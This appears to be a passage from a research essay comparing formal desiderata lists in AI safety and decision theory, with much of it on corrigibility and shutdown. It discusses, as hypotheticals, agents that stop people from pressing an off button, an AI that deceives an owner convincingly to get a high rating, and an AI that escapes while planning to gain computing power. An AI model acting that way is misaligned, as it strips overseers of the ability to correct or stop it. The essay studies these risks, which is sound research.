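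This method gives more weight to authors who prove several variants of a result. Eckersley's three versions, with complete rankings, partial rankings and probabilities, all come from the same cycle. Counting them as one would leave conflicts in 10 of 14 versions.

### A survey of impossibility results

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) covers a much wider field, including control theory, economics and machine learning. Its main table has 44 named entries, from Gödel's theorems to limits on explaining an AI's decisions. The table marks seven as unproved, five as proved only loosely, and one as proved in one version but not in another.

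Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey includes only negative results, so it can't show how often a set of conditions turns out to be compatible. Most of its entries also concern something other than a list of desiderata. They sort the results by mechanism, and only five are trade-offs, where several desirable properties can't all hold at once. Those five include Arrow's theorem on voting, Arrhenius's theorems and Eckersley's paper.

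Their largest group concerns the limits of deduction. They note that the vast majority of these results combine Cantor's diagonal argument with the liar's paradox. The conflicts in four of the eight formal lists above (logical uncertainty, learning from proofs, self-knowledge and trust in successors) also rely on this kind of self-reference, so they are much weaker evidence of a general pattern than four independent conflicts would be.

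The survey's entry on "uninterruptibility", the claim that people can't always switch off an intelligent agent, is the closest to the shutdown results above. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark it as proved only under limited assumptions, and say researchers have shown both possibilities and impossibilities under specific conditions.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also found that some theorems have hidden assumptions. One of Yampolskiy's earlier results is that people can't remain safely in control of a superior intelligence. They point out that the proof covers only explicit control, in which the agent takes every instruction literally. The proof applies equally to controlling another person, or even oneself.

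## What the lists that led to constructions have in common

Five of the eight formal lists led to a construction that meets all or part of the list, and three led only to a conflict. The table compares the lists on five features that might explain the difference. For lists with a construction, the entries describe the version of the conditions that the construction meets.

| Feature | Lists with a construction (of 5) | Lists with only a conflict (of 3) |
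|---|---|---|
| The conditions are formal and apply to one agreed class of objects | 5 | 2 |
| One condition implies most of the others | 1 | 0 |
| The conditions allow error or hold only in the limit | 4 | 1 |
| No condition requires exact self-reference | 5 | 3 |
| No condition has an "otherwise" clause that hides a trade-off | 5 | 1 |

Some entries are debatable, and eight lists can't settle much, but the counts do weaken a few tempting explanations.

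### Features that explain little

Every list with a construction has formal conditions, because a condition must be stated formally before anyone can prove that an object meets it. But Arrhenius's conditions on populations are just as formal, and no ranking meets all of them. Unlike the other lists in the table, the 2015 shutdown list has no class of objects that researchers agree on. The construction covers an agent that can't rewrite its own rewards, so Nayebi's impossibility result, which covers environments where an agent can, doesn't apply to it.

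The conditions don't have to be formal at first, either. Garrabrant and colleagues state all seventeen in ordinary language, then derive formal versions of conditions 2 to 11 from a formal version of condition 12 (approximate inexploitability). Their algorithm also meets several formal conditions that Savage published in 1967, decades before the algorithm existed. This gives some reason to doubt that they chose their formal versions to suit the algorithm.

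The logical uncertainty list is the only one on which one condition implies most of the others. Eisenstat's prior, the trust parameter and reflective oracles were all constructed without such a condition, so a construction doesn't require one. But having one may explain how many conditions a construction can meet. Logical induction meets twelve, and no other construction in the count meets more than five. Such a condition also makes the result more convincing, because Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm for only two conditions and the other ten are a bit like successful predictions.

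Self-reference is a poor predictor of failure. Four of the eight lists have conflicts that rely on it, and all four later led to constructions. The three lists that have a conflict but no construction don't involve self-reference.

One possible reason is that a paradoxical sentence often causes trouble only at a single threshold. Open intervals resolve the self-knowledge paradox by leaving the agent unsure at exactly one half, and reflective oracles may answer at random when a probability equals the threshold. The conflict in population ethics doesn't depend on a single threshold, because it comes from comparing a thousand excellent lives with a million poor ones.

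This can't be the whole explanation. The proof against Gaifman inductivity still holds under rounding because its two thresholds, 1/3 and 2/3, are far apart, and the trolling argument holds under rounding too. Garrabrant and colleagues had to drop Gaifman inductivity, and Eisenstat had to change what counts as evidence.

### Room for error and hidden trade-offs

Four of the five lists with constructions allow some error. Logical inductors meet most of their conditions only in the limit, self-knowledge is required only for open intervals, trust in a successor covers one step fewer than the successor's own proof, and players with a reflective oracle need to give only nearly best responses. Learning from proofs is the exception, because both the impossible version and the version that Eisenstat met require probabilities to any requested accuracy.

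Allowing error doesn't always remove a conflict. Thornley's shutdown list requires competence instead of perfection and still leads to a conflict. Eckersley allowed for error in comparisons between populations, but at least one of the four comparisons still had to have a 25% chance of being wrong. Gaifman inductivity is itself a condition about a limit. Allowing error does seem to remove a conflict when the conflict depends on exactness.

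Hidden trade-offs best distinguish the lists that didn't lead to constructions from those that did. Under both shutdown lists, the agent must behave safely and "otherwise" pursue its goals, but neither list specifies how much of its goals the agent should give up for a little more safety. None of the conditions that the five constructions meet leaves a trade-off unspecified like this. Population ethics is the exception, since its conditions conflict without a hidden trade-off.

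An "otherwise" clause can be harmless. Logical inductors meet the condition on statistical patterns, which in effect requires a reasoner to follow the frequencies if it knows nothing better. That clause is harmless because the reasoner loses nothing by switching from the frequencies to a proof when one arrives, whereas an agent that wants paperclips does lose something when it shuts down.

A commenter on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (Yudkowsky, 2022) described the difficulty as the difference between "If A, then prefer B" and "Prefer (if A, then B)". If A is "someone presses the button" and B is "the agent shuts down", an agent that prefers "if A, then B" to be true can make it true by stopping anyone from pressing the button. We want an agent that starts to prefer B once A has happened and has no preference about A itself. The commenter compared this to the "detach" function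 in the machine-learning library PyTorch, which lets a number pass forward through a calculation but prevents training from adjusting whatever produced that number. Utility indifference is meant to do something similar to an agent's incentives.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Two of the eight lists have such a clause, and both are among the three with only a conflict. If the clause were unrelated to the outcome, the probability of this would be 3/28, or about 11%. The two lists are also versions of the same problem, so they are closer to one data point than two.

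### Small changes that removed a conflict

We can learn more about what matters by comparing cases where researchers changed one thing and a conflict disappeared. But researchers can remove a conflict just by requiring less, so we also need to know whether each change kept the original aim.

One test is to look for an object that meets the new conditions but that supporters of the old condition would have rejected for reasons they had already given. If such an object exists, the change gave up part of the aim.

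| Change | Reason for the original condition | What the new version lets in |
|---|---|---|
| From updating on a sentence to updating on being shown it | A reasoner shouldn't want to rewrite itself before it sees a proof | Nothing that this reason excludes |
| From exact self-knowledge to open intervals | An agent should be able to reason about its own beliefs | An agent unsure about exact boundary values |
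| From truth to provability | A reasoner should learn general laws from their instances | A reasoner that never becomes confident of a law |
| From one reward to ranked rewards | A safe agent should also be useful | An agent too short-sighted for long projects |

Eisenstat's change passes the test. A reasoner that sees a proof also learns that it has been shown one, so the new evidence describes the situation more fully than the old. The reasoner still updates by Bayes' theorem, so it has no new reason to rewrite itself. Many people would reject the prior because it is bad at finding patterns, but pattern-finding wasn't on the original list. Under the test, it therefore counts as a condition missing from the list rather than one the change gave up.

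Open intervals come very close to passing. An agent whose probability for a sentence is 0.4 but who is sure that it is 0.6 violates both the old condition and the new one. The new condition allows an agent that can't tell whether its probability is exactly 0.5 or slightly lower, and it's hard to think of a reason to object to that in itself. The agent can still procrastinate, but exact self-knowledge wasn't meant to prevent that.

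The change from truth to provability gives up more. Putnam wanted the probabilities to be a design for a "learning machine" that extrapolates regularities. Without the Gaifman condition, a reasoner can see endless black ravens and never give "all ravens are black" more than a 50% chance, which is the behavior that supporters of the condition wanted to rule out.

Mercier and colleagues complain that a program can approach their probabilities only in the limit. They object because nobody can guarantee even roughly how fast the error shrinks, not because they reject limits as such. Statisticians often use results about infinitely large samples to analyse finite ones, but they have a rough idea of how quickly the error falls as the sample grows.

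Mercier and colleagues also reject the easier option of allowing only sentences about numbers up to some stated bound. A program can check such sentences, so their probabilities would be computable. But the language couldn't express a general law, which defeats the purpose of a rich language.

Ranked rewards are a poor example of a small change. Nayebi's agent still maximizes a single weighted sum, so ranking the rewards can't be what removed the conflict. The construction also leaves out reward rewriting and uses the looser reading of "otherwise".

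With this change, Nayebi's agent can still do some useful work when it makes a single decision, but it loses much of its usefulness on longer tasks. For repeated decisions, the proof requires the agent to value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. Anyone who wanted a useful agent would reject one that values future rewards so little.

The test works only if people write down why they want each condition. It would be easier to apply if each condition came with an example of an object it should exclude.

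Mercier and colleagues find impossibility theorems useful because such a result "clearly lays out the options for how to move forward". In the simplest case, researchers can drop or weaken any one of the conditions. But a condition may already follow from the others, as one did in their case, and dropping it then leaves the impossibility in place. Before treating a condition as optional, researchers should check that some object meets all the others.

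### What Yudkowsky's challenge produced

Yudkowsky's 2022 post challenged readers to list principles that would let a limited AI carry out one task without destroying the world. Other people had suggested that many researchers could have written his earlier list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, and he doubted this. He had already written about 2,200 words of such principles as part of a novel, and he published them soon after the challenge.

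Readers replied with several lists. One, written in about 40 minutes, has fifteen items, including penalties for acquiring resources and for thinking too much. Another reader called it the best list so far. But it also suggests an AI whose ultimate goal is to stop existing, and a critic objected that a powerful AI with that goal might destroy everything so that nobody could rebuild it.

A second list, built around locality, requires that an AI not affect, reason about or optimize anything outside a small region of space and time. Its author calls these three conditions "mutually incompatible in cases of any reasonable complexity", because an AI can't avoid accidental effects outside the region without thinking about what is there. The author would choose problems where the conditions don't conflict, and otherwise have the AI stop and report an error. A system that followed the whole list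 probably wouldn't do anything directly useful at first, but people would learn something from its error messages.

The instruction to stop and report improves on "otherwise" because it specifies what to do when conditions conflict. Under a similar rule in a list by Lauro Langosco, the AI should pause and notify its operators if its instructions are unclear or if its task would limit their ability to shut it down. It should also settle for something like a 99% chance of success instead of maximizing it.

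Another reader deliberately left the AI's motives to others and listed external safeguards, such as special hardware, filtered network traffic and automatic power cuts. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* also led to at least one longer essay, *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, which expands one of the replies.

These lists contain plenty of ideas, but no definition of a class of objects and no proof that anything meets their conditions. They would be "never formal" by the standards of the main count.

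### Lists or a single principle

The usual defence of lists is that each item guards against a different failure. If designers misunderstand what makes an agent corrigible, a working off switch may still save them. One reply to Yudkowsky's challenge similarly argues that if people approach the problem from different directions, their lists are less likely to all miss the same thing.

Christiano objected that a list of corrigible behaviours is at the wrong level of abstraction. Designers need to know what would cause a system to behave in those ways. In his example, a cleaner breaks a valuable vase and can:

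1. tell the owner;
2. clean up and keep quiet;
3. make a weak attempt to hide the damage;
4. buy a replacement and lie convincingly.

The owner's rating falls from the first option to the third, then jumps for the fourth because the owner never finds out. The behaviours that get high ratings therefore form two groups, one honest and one deceptive, with badly rated behaviours in between. Christiano thinks this difference is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on a long list of rules. But he couldn't say how to define the two groups precisely for all behaviours, and doubted that the obvious ways of keeping an AI in the honest group would work reliably.

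Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, goes further and argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only ultimate goal. The AI would try to keep its "principal", the people in charge of it, able to correct its mistakes. Obedience, honesty and caution should then follow from this goal. Harms worries that if they are separate goals, the AI may sacrifice one for another, for example by deceiving people a little to keep its impact low.

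In an example from Harms, an AI is repairing a spaceship's life-support system when the captain tells it to shut down. An AI with a separate goal of shutting down immediately might do so and endanger the crew. An AI that wants the captain to stay in control would explain the problem and offer to finish the repair first.

Harms wrote a formula for the principal's power that subtracted how well things would go in a comparison case, so an agent could raise its score by making that case terrible. Harms later noticed that the comparison case was the one where people's actions match their real values, which is how people normally act. The formula would therefore have rewarded an AI for ruining the world. Harms withdrew the formula but not the general strategy.

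In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion with Harms, the former MIRI researcher Jeremy Gillen raises a more basic objection. He doubts that aiming for corrigibility alone would make a superintelligent AI behave any better on an early attempt. There is little evidence either way. When the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested the idea, and there were no benchmarks or training runs.

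Logical induction suggests a way to use both approaches. Garrabrant and colleagues built their algorithm around one criterion but checked it against a long list. The list gave them no method for building the algorithm, but it let them see how much the criterion achieved. Harms's formula would have failed a similar check against even a short list that included "don't ruin the world". Lists seem more useful for testing a principle than for replacing one. The locality list comes with a related warning that some of its items would be dangerous as goals for the AI itself, although they are sensible guides for its designers.

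This doesn't fully answer the defenders of lists, who want backup protections inside the finished system as well as tests before it is built. Harms accepts some of these protections, such as an off switch that cuts the power.

### Whether idealized conditions matter for real systems

Some critics doubt that conditions on ideal agents tell us much about the systems people will build. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* responds to the argument that an AI with even slightly wrong goals would be disastrous. It accepts that this is a problem for an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, but argues that we don't need to build one. It also argues that the danger is less worrying for systems of intermediate ability, which could help with later safety research.

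If that is right, the shutdown theorems matter much less in practice. Thornley's third theorem, for example, is about agents patient enough to sacrifice something now for a later benefit. An AI that cares only about finishing today's task has less reason to resist being switched off tomorrow.

The argument for the external safeguards is more practical. Engineers reject designs they can't check, so people could treat an AI like a contractor and turn down any plan they don't understand. Another reader replied that the AI has to do a lot of thinking before it submits a plan. More computing power would help it plan, so it may have a reason to escape during that stage, when no human is checking each step.

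Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important*, replies to readers who did not think it would be very hard to design a corrigible agent for a simplified model. Raemon recalls a passage saying, roughly, that its authors were strongly confident the problem is hard really because of intuitions they gained from their technical work. This reasonably explains their confidence, but it gives outsiders little to check. The year of failed attempts on logical uncertainty is a reason to treat such confidence with caution.

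The results on logical uncertainty don't depend on an agent's goals or patience. They apply to any program, including a neural network, that is required to have coherent beliefs about all of arithmetic. But nobody needs a language model to meet that requirement. For these results, the practical question is whether a similar conflict appears among the much smaller set of claims a real system has to judge.
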